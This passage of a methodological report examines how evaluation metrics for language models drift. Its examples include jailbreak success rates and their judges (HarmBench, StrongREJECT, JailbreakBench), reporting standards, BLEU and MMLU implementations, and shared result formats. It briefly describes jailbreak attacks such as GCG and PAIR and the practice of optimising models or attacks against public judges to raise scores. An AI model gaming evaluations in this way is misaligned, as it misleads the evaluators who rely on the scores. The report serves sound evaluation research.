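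Reporting the components of a ratio is easier because it needs only a few extra numbers. Batzner and colleagues give the example of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Researchers divide the model's total loss by the length of the text and raise e to the result, but some measure length in tokens and others in words.

| Model | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word |
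|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |

Each row is based on one total loss, and all rows use the same text. OPT's perplexity is twice Llama's per token but 1.4 times Llama's per word. The per-token gap is larger because Llama splits the text into more tokens, so its total loss is divided by a larger number. If a paper reports the total loss, token count and word count, readers can compute either version.

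### Several judges and error bars

Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting results from more than one widely used judge. They scored about 5.3 million responses with HarmBench's classifier and the small trained version of StrongREJECT. The success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models. The gap varied a lot even among four models built from the same Mistral model, so a reader could not correct for the choice of judge by subtracting a constant.

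The paper should give each judge's rate separately, because the average of a strict judge's rate and a lenient judge's rate matches neither definition of success. The range between judges should not be treated as a confidence interval, because if all the judges make the same mistake, the range can be narrow and still exclude the true rate.

Beyer and colleagues also advise checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence, since a new method can produce text unlike anything the judge has seen. A sample that size will catch a judge that fails badly, but it is too small to correct precisely for the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flags 5 of 50 harmless responses, its true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 21%.

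Error bars show how much of a difference chance could explain. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 requests are compatible with a true rate between 42% and 58%. Yet only 16.0% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Error bars are easy to get wrong when a tester makes repeated attempts at the same goal. Suppose a tester samples ten responses to each of 100 goals, and 200 of the 1,000 responses succeed. Treating them as 1,000 independent results gives an interval of 18% to 23%. But if the model always complies with 20 goals and never with the other 80, the extra responses add no information about goals outside the test, and the interval should be 13% to 29%. NIST, the US standards agency, has used data from 22 models on three benchmarks to show how a statistical model can break down this variation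 and estimate how hard each item is.

### Bridge runs

When researchers change a metric's definition, they can keep earlier and later results comparable with a bridge run, which scores the same models under both definitions. The Grok 4.1 model card shows why disclosing a change is useful and what a bridge run would add.

The refusal test in the card contains several thousand harmful requests in six languages. xAI had mistakenly used only the English requests for its earlier cards, and it warns that the new results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Grok 4.1 answered 7% of the requests with reasoning on and 5% with it off. The disclosure is good because it identifies the error and the affected cards, and prevents readers from treating the difference as a change in the model.

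However, the card gives no refusal results for an older model on the corrected test, so readers can't tell whether Grok 4.1 refuses more reliably than Grok 4. The new test includes the English requests, so xAI could have partly answered this question with almost no work by calculating an English-only rate from responses it already had.

Invented figures show why that would help.

| Harmful requests answered | English only (old definition) | All six languages (new definition) |
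|---|---|---|
| Older model | 3% (published) | 9% |
| Newer model | 2% | 7% (published) |

The published rate rises from 3% to 7%, although the newer model is safer under both definitions. Also publishing the newer model's 2% rate in English would show that it improved in that language. Testing the older model in all six languages would show that the improvement extends beyond English, but this requires generating new responses, which is possible only while the older model is still available.

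A bridge run on one model does not show how to convert other models' scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test that OpenAI ran in a format where the model picks one correct answer. OpenAI's o1 and the newer o3 both scored 59%. When the test's developer later used its recommended format, in which the model must identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. No formula could convert 59% into both 44% and 35%. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole change.

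The best time for a bridge run is before the old judge or test becomes unavailable. Bean and colleagues advise anyone who adapts a benchmark to report results on both the original and the new version. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, similarly recommends recording what changed in a test, why, and how the change affected the results.

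### Formal standards and their effect

Several formal standards now cover much of this checklist. One of them, STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological risk. They cover the number of items, the scoring method, the exact model version, the number of runs and whether anyone compared an automated judge's scores with people's, among other details. STREAM covers only how well developers report a test, so a report on a badly designed test could still satisfy it.

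NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary practices in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft suggests reporting item-level results alongside totals and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want NIST to suggest also reporting how much results vary between repeated runs of each task. Two models can both succeed 70% of the time, but one may always fail the same tasks while the other fails unpredictably, which is harder to plan around.

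The international guidance, published in July 2026, builds on NIST's draft. It recommends always using the same scoring criteria and judges within a comparison, but allows different prompts for different models when the aim is to find each one's best performance. It also recommends checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample.

None of these standards was written for the metrics in alignment papers. The international guidance explicitly leaves out adversarial testing and tests of how a model tends to behave, so it doesn't cover most measurements of attack success and honesty. NIST's draft focuses on abilities, although many of its practices would also work for alignment metrics.

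There is much less evidence that standards change what people report. Reed and colleagues compared STREAM with reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were met fully or in part by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. For example, no report gave a sample question or fully described how the testers prompted the model. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the study is only a baseline for measuring the standard's effect. The three researchers also helped to write STREAM, although they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They had the impression that reports were already becoming more detailed, so a later improvement would not necessarily be due to the standard.

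NeurIPS, one of the six conferences in the review by Bean and colleagues, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019 that covers error bars. The review's figure of 16.0% for statistical comparisons shows that the practice remained rare in the field as a whole, but it combines all six conferences, so it can't show whether the checklist helped.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, grouping them by model, benchmark and metric. In 96.5% of these groups, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Temperature was missing from 93.9% of the groups and maximum response length from 95.6%. Where both a developer and an outside evaluator had reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' records contained none of these settings, while the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of them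 on average.

These figures probably overstate how much researchers leave out. The survey uses a database filled partly from leaderboards and software logs, so it may not include a temperature stated in a paper's appendix. But anyone comparing thousands of results depends on such databases, and a setting missing from them is of little use for that comparison.

In 181 cases, several organisations reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark. Their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold in 94 of these cases (51.9%). The threshold does not account for sampling noise, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

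Reuel and colleagues write that evaluators have not widely adopted forms and checklists they must fill in by hand. Their system fills in most fields from existing records and shows readers what is missing. This saves evaluators work, but it can't recover a setting that nobody recorded.

### Whether to fix definitions

The main reason to fix a metric's definition is that results can then accumulate. Researchers can compare a new model with last year's without rerunning the old tests, and if a score looks odd, they can rule out a change in definition and look for an error. For example, readers of xAI's honesty results can compare Grok 4.5 with Grok 4.6, because both were scored on tests with the same name, but they can't tell how either compares with Grok 4.

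Keeping a metric's definition fixed can also preserve early mistakes. Researchers kept scoring attacks by searching replies for refusal phrases long after others had shown that this method counted useless replies as successes. Some interpretability researchers likewise kept using zero ablation mainly for continuity, although this did not make their scores comparable with earlier ones.

Researchers may also optimise for a fixed test. Bean and colleagues warn that when many researchers try to improve on the same benchmark, they select methods that suit that benchmark specifically. Beyer and colleagues give the example of R2D2, a model trained to resist the GCG jailbreak attack. R2D2 also resists other attacks that push a model to begin its reply with a set phrase such as "Sure, here", but it remains vulnerable to PAIR, which uses another language model to rewrite the request. If GCG had been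 the only standard attack, R2D2 would have looked much safer than it was.

Supporters of varied tests add that agreement between different tests is stronger evidence than repeated success on one, which is true if the tests measure the same construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) therefore looks for convergent and discriminant validity in a set of tests. Using several tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness under one name has produced more confusion than confirmation, because the tests often disagree about the same reasoning.

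Beyer and colleagues favour more standardisation but also present the case against it. They argue that language is ambiguous, so a fully objective measure of jailbreaking may be impossible, and the best approach may be to keep refining judges as researchers find their faults. They also point out that image generation advanced rapidly despite metrics that matched human perception poorly. This suggests that drift need not stop progress, since a large improvement will show up on almost any reasonable metric. But detecting small differences between attacks, or showing that models have become safer since last year, requires scores that mean the same thing.

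Some evaluations don't need a common definition. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that in August 2026 NIST released a draft method for organisations to build their own tests instead of using one-size-fits-all ones. A hospital deciding whether to use a chatbot should test it on the questions its own patients ask, even if no other hospital can use the result. If several hospitals want to pool their results, they can add a small set of shared questions with a shared scoring rule.

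For published research, these cases support keeping each version of a definition unchanged and giving any revision a new version number. The attacks, prompts and judges can still vary within a version, which makes it harder to optimise for one test. When researchers find a mistake in the definition, they should correct it and report both versions for at least one more round of models. They can drop the old version once a bridge run has linked the two series, even if some older results never get a corrected score.

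## Shared benchmarks and software libraries: what they have standardised

A clear definition makes numbers comparable only if teams compute the metric the same way. Shared software helps because everyone who runs the same version applies the same formula. A shared benchmark can also supply the test items, the judge and the aggregation rule. The best-documented attempt to standardise a metric through software comes from machine translation.

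### BLEU and SacreBLEU

BLEU scores a machine translation from 0 to 100 by comparing it with one or more human translations, called references. The formula is

BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

where pₙ is the share of the translation's n-word sequences that also appear in a reference, wₙ is the weight for each length (usually 1 to 4 words), and BP is a penalty for translations that are too short. Every pₙ depends on where the program thinks one word ends and the next begins. If it splits "rich-text" into separate pieces, the sequences change, and the score changes with them.

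In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) measured how much text processing choices change BLEU scores. One system's German-to-English output scored 31.2 when Post split the text with a common tool and 33.0 with the method used by WMT, the field's annual conference. This 1.8-point gap was the largest among 12 language directions, and the average was about 1.0. Ignoring capital letters raised the 33.0 score to 34.2. Papers often reported gains smaller than these differences for new translation methods.

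Post also looked for the settings in seven influential papers and could not determine them with certainty for four. Many researchers did not know that one popular English–German test set existed in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences.

Post's remedy was a program called SacreBLEU, which downloads the test set and splits the text itself, so users never handle the references. It also prints a version string that lists the test set, number of references, treatment of capitals, method of splitting and software version. Scores with the same string are comparable. Post followed the example of research on parsing (the analysis of sentence structure), where one scoring program and its settings file had kept results comparable for decades.

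*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers published from 2010 to 2020, of which 98.8% used BLEU. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers compared their results with scores copied from earlier papers, a practice that was rare before 2015. SacreBLEU was gaining users but was far from widely adopted. Some researchers compared SacreBLEU scores with scores from other tools, and many left out the version string, which removed most of the benefit.

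Marie and colleagues also showed that a copied score can hide differences in how the text was processed. They processed one Japanese-to-English translation in several common ways, and its score ranged from 25.5 to 27.8. The top two systems in that year's competition were only 1.1 points apart.

The survey does not show that SacreBLEU reduced the number of invalid comparisons. In 2019 and 2020, 38 papers (17.4%) combined every bad practice that Marie and colleagues tracked: they relied on BLEU alone, copied scores, did not use SacreBLEU, ran no significance test and compared systems that used different data. The survey ends only two years after SacreBLEU appeared, so any effect may have come later. *TensorBLEU* (2025) calls SacreBLEU the gold standard for published scores, which suggests that its standing has grown, but one paper's description does not establish how widely it is used.

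Even if every paper had used SacreBLEU, differences in training data would still have affected the results, because SacreBLEU standardises only the scoring. When Marie and colleagues removed long sentences from a system's training data, a routine step that papers rarely describe, its English-to-German score fell from 30.9 to as low as 26.6. Two teams can report the same version string after training their systems on different text.

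### ROUGE and the risk of shared errors

Popular software can also spread mistakes, as happened with ROUGE, a metric for summaries. *Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) reviewed more than two thousand publications that used ROUGE. Most omitted settings needed to reproduce their scores, and many used unofficial packages with bugs that produced wrong scores. Because papers rarely cited their software, readers usually could not tell which scores were wrong.

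A widely used package can make numbers look more comparable than they are. Researchers who download it have little reason to check the formula, and a bug in it affects all of them. Reporting the package version lets readers identify the affected scores after someone finds a bug.

### Three implementations of MMLU

MMLU is a test of general knowledge with four-option questions in 57 subjects, so scoring it should be simple. In 2023, users of a public ranking of language models noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B model had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face, the company that ran the ranking, investigated the difference in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* by running three implementations of the test on the same models: the original code, Stanford's HELM library and the Evaluation Harness, a library from the research group EleutherAI.

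| Model | Original code | HELM | Evaluation Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Falcon-40B ranked third under the first two implementations and first under the Harness. GPT-NeoX-20B scored close to the 25% expected from guessing under two of the three implementations and clearly above it under the third.

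The prompts differed slightly, for instance in whether the word "Choices" came before the options, but the implementations differed more in what they counted as the model's answer. The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and ignored everything else the model might have written. HELM required the model to produce the right letter. The Harness compared the probabilities of each complete answer, both letter and text.

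Volunteers rewrote the Harness version to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model on its ranking. This was a good repair because it replaced all the old scores instead of mixing them with new ones, and because the published table lets readers see how the definition affected eight models' scores. But the Harness has now had two versions of "MMLU", so a Harness score is ambiguous unless the paper states which version of the library produced it. Hugging Face published the exact code versions for this reason.

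Two of the three conflicting implementations came from libraries designed to make evaluation consistent. Each library gave consistent results, but scores differed between libraries. Fixing one library did not make scores comparable across the field. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) still described several problems with the comparability of MMLU scores. Stanford CRFM responded with a new ranking that used standard prompts, and published every prompt and prediction.

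### What the alignment tools fix

The tools for alignment metrics differ in how much of the measurement they control.

| Tool | Test data | Judge or baseline | Aggregation | What users still decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Fixed | Fixed classifiers | Share of test cases that succeed | How long an attack searches for its prompts |
| JailbreakBench | Fixed | Fixed model and instructions | Share of requests; records the number of queries | The attack's code and query budget |
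| StrongREJECT | Fixed | Fixed instructions; fixed model in one version only | Average score | The judge model, and any cut-off |
| SAELens | Open | Zero ablation by default | Set by the code | The texts and the place in the model |
| SAEBench | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed for each evaluation | Which scores to emphasise |
| Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark | Fixed | Fixed | Two defined measures | Which measure to report |
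| Inspect | Open | Open | Average by default | Almost everything except the code |

### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten papers on automated attacks and found nine different evaluation set-ups. It also found that the maximum length of the model's response, which earlier papers had not standardised, could change the attack success rate by up to 30% when researchers judged success by searching for phrases.

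HarmBench supplies 510 harmful behaviours and classifiers to judge the model's responses. It sets the response length at 512 tokens and has the model always choose the most likely next token. For requests to reproduce copyrighted text, a separate program checks whether the response contains that text, which leaves less room for interpretation. Attack developers may tune their methods on 100 of the behaviours but not on the other 410.

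These rules remove most of the choices that caused false disagreement between earlier papers. The main choice they leave open is the query budget, because HarmBench scores an attack's final prompts the same way regardless of how many queries the attack used to find them.

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) deliberately standardised less of the attack in *JailbreakBench*. They fix 100 harmful requests, the system prompts, the chat templates and a judge based on Llama 3 70B, but not the attack code. They argue that a fair test of a defence needs an attack adapted to it, and that a fixed attack would make weak defences look strong. The benchmark does not equalise the number of queries that attacks use, but its public ranking lists the average beside each success rate. For one defended Llama 2 model, the listed averages ranged from 25 to 12.8 million queries.

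JailbreakBench also offers early evidence of how researchers use such tools. Two months after its release, Chao and colleagues listed ten papers that had already used part of it, including Google's report on Gemini 1.5. Of the other nine, six used the requests, two used the collection of attack prompts and one used the judge's instructions. Researchers adopted the benchmark quickly, but papers that used it may have only test items in common. To reduce drift, they would also need to share the judge and the sampling settings.

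JailbreakBench and HarmBench overlap. Of JailbreakBench's 100 requests, 27 came from HarmBench and a related competition, and 18 came from AdvBench, an older set. Similar results on all three are therefore weaker confirmation of a finding than similar results on three independent benchmarks would be.

Adoption and good design do not show that published success rates have become more comparable. The *GuidedBench* survey found that keyword searches were still common, but it included papers written before the shared judges existed, so it cannot show a trend. A count like that of Marie and colleagues could show one if it were repeated every year for jailbreak papers.

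Maple and colleagues point out that openness also lets developers train models on public prompts and optimise attacks or defences against public judges, which raises scores without improving robustness. Mazeika and colleagues had already seen a version of this problem in papers that reported success on the same metric their attack was built to maximise. They recommend using a different classifier for the final score.

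### One StrongREJECT formula, several scores

StrongREJECT has one formula but two official judges. Souly and colleagues informally surveyed AI researchers and found them equally split between preferring a judge hosted by a company and preferring to run one themselves. They therefore released both written instructions that work with any language model and a small trained judge with fixed parameters. The trained judge will give the same results in five years. The instructions are easier to use, but their results can change whenever a company updates the model used with them.

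Later papers have turned the same formula into different metrics. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) keeps the original scale from 0 to 1, while Nguyen and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.5. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) counts any score above 0 as a failure of the model's safeguards, and also uses a stricter cut-off of 0.5 or more.

Suppose five responses score 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

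| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Average score | 0.35 |
| Share above 0 | 60% |
| Share at or above 0.5 | 40% |
| Share above 0.5 | 20% |

The formula produces only multiples of one eighth, so a score of exactly 0.5 can easily occur. In this example, changing the threshold from "above 0.5" to "at or above 0.5" doubles the reported rate.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* adds an aggregation rule to its cut-off, sampling up to 25 responses to each prompt and counting the prompt if any response qualifies. Its results are still clear because it states both cut-offs and names the exact version of the StrongREJECT code. Nguyen and colleagues ran the instructions on a Qwen model and renamed the judge "SR-Q", since the original accuracy tests had used a different model. The new name helps keep readers from assuming that the scores are interchangeable.

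Benchmarks for reasoning models must specify whether the judge sees the model's reasoning, which the 2024 benchmark did not need to settle. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* gives the judge only the final answer. A model that writes harmful details in its reasoning and then refuses is therefore scored as safe, though a judge that also read the reasoning might score it differently.

### Tools for sparse autoencoders and circuits

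SAELens, the shared SAE library, standardises code more than measurement. Two teams that use its default loss-recovered score will both use zero ablation and the same averaging, but their scores can still differ because they chose different texts or layers. Researchers who use another library may not even use the same formula. In the AI Safety Foundation's library, for example, the documentation does not match the code.

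SAEBench, introduced in 2025, runs eight evaluations, including loss recovered, on over 200 SAEs, so a new SAE can be compared with many others under identical conditions. Having eight scores also makes it harder to present one ambiguous percentage as a measure of overall quality. But a paper can still highlight the evaluation on which its SAE does best, and SAEBench does not make older loss-recovered figures comparable with its own.

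The clearest benefit comes from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Because its procedure is fixed, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* could reuse published scores without rerunning the older methods. The 2025 competition also used that procedure to compare its entries. Both comparisons are valid, but they do not show how many papers on circuits still use their own ablation and formula.

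### Inspect and its shared evaluations

The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, a general framework for running evaluations, in 2024. Inspect handles the prompts, model calls and logs, and whoever writes an evaluation chooses its data and scoring. If a user runs each item several times, Inspect averages the results by default, but the user can choose another rule, such as counting an item as a success if any run succeeds. Two teams can therefore run the same evaluation in Inspect and report different metrics, one a single-attempt success rate and the other a best-of-k rate.

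A companion collection, Inspect Evals, provides ready-made versions of published tests, including TruthfulQA and StrongREJECT. These specify more than the framework does, because they include data and a scoring method. They are also reimplementations, and reimplementation is how the three versions of MMLU arose. Comparing each version's results with those in the original paper would show whether it measures the same thing. Widespread use of Inspect would not show this, because many people can use an evaluation that differs from the original test.

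The main advantage of such frameworks may be their logs, which save the responses that another team needs for rescoring.

### How drift returns

A benchmark's definition can change after researchers have agreed on it, sometimes without anyone deciding to change it. Batzner and colleagues reran a HELM test and got different questions from the official run. They traced the mismatch to other software that HELM used to process the data, which had changed the order of the rows, so the same instructions selected different examples. In such a case, researchers need to save the list of items they used as well as keep to one version of the benchmark.

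Definitions can also drift when teams make local copies of a metric. A team may need a faster version, or one that runs during training, as *TensorBLEU* provides for BLEU. This is fine if the team checks the copy against the standard program and uses the standard program for published results. The problem arises when someone later cites the copy's scores under the original name.

Judge models can also become unavailable. TruthfulQA's original judge was lost when OpenAI retired the underlying GPT-3 models. This is less of a risk for HarmBench's classifiers, JailbreakBench's judge and the small StrongREJECT judge, because anyone can store their parameters. Stored judges can still become outdated. HarmBench's main text classifier, for example, is based on Llama 2, and its accuracy on responses from 2024 does not show that it is accurate on responses from much newer models. Keeping the classifier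 preserves the definition in use but may increase the error. If researchers replace it, they need a bridge run.

Researchers often have a sound reason to use a subset. Souly and colleagues note that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests ask for instructions to make a bomb, so the full set gives that topic too much weight. Nguyen and colleagues used a 50-request subset that an earlier team had made to remove such repetition. The subset is probably a better test, but a success rate on it is not a success rate on the full AdvBench, so a table that lists both under one heading will mislead readers.

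Rankings can change their contents in the same way. The Open LLM Leaderboard had four tests, including MMLU, when the dispute over LLaMA arose. According to Hugging Face, the version that began in June 2024 used six and replaced MMLU with a harder test, MMLU-Pro. A model's average on "the Open LLM Leaderboard" therefore measures something different before and after that date. Hugging Face has since archived the project, which had evaluated more than 11,000 models. The old scores remain a useful record, but researchers can no longer submit a new model for comparison under the same conditions.

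### Common formats for results

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 standardise the record of each result without changing the tests. The largest for which figures are available is Every Eval Ever, by Batzner and colleagues, which launched in February 2026. Each record lists who ran the evaluation, which model they tested, the settings, and how to read the metric, including its range and whether higher is better. An optional second file holds the model's response to every item. Converters accept logs from HELM, the Evaluation Harness and Inspect, and according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, others convert results from popular rankings.

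By May 2026 the collection held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks in 31 original formats. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the evaluations would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in computing alone. The collection can include both of LLaMA-65B's MMLU scores as valid records and show the difference in software beside them. Contributors cannot overwrite an accepted record and must publish a correction instead, so readers can see what changed.

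The records are much less complete than the format allows.

| Detail | Average share of records that include it |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Identity of the metric | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Service or platform that ran the model | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum response length | 23% |

These averages give each of the 31 formats equal weight. If every result counts equally instead, the platform is missing or unknown for 98% of them, because the formats with the most results tend to omit it.

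Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards partly on this collection. The system traces each score from a family of tests down to the exact metric. For example, it traces a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, to accuracy on a subset called MATH-500, so a reader can see that the figure does not describe the whole benchmark. It also treats "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" as the same model. It lists 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, fewer than Every Eval Ever. Merging duplicate names may explain part of the gap, though the two projects may also cover different results.

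A common format makes disagreements easier to find only when at least two results exist to compare. In Reuel and colleagues' data, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. For those pairs, a record can describe how the score was computed, but there is no second score that might expose an error.

Another project, OpenEval, organises its collection by individual test item, which would let researchers rescore or reweight the items. Hugging Face launched Community Evals in the same month as Every Eval Ever, and EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to show a score on a model's page with a link to the full record. That link could help with a common cause of drift, people copying a score without its definition.

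None of these collections yet provides evidence that researchers now define metrics more consistently. Batzner and colleagues required very few fields because a stricter rule would have excluded most existing results. This made the collection large, but it also allows entries that report an attack success rate without the number of attempts or the name of the judge.
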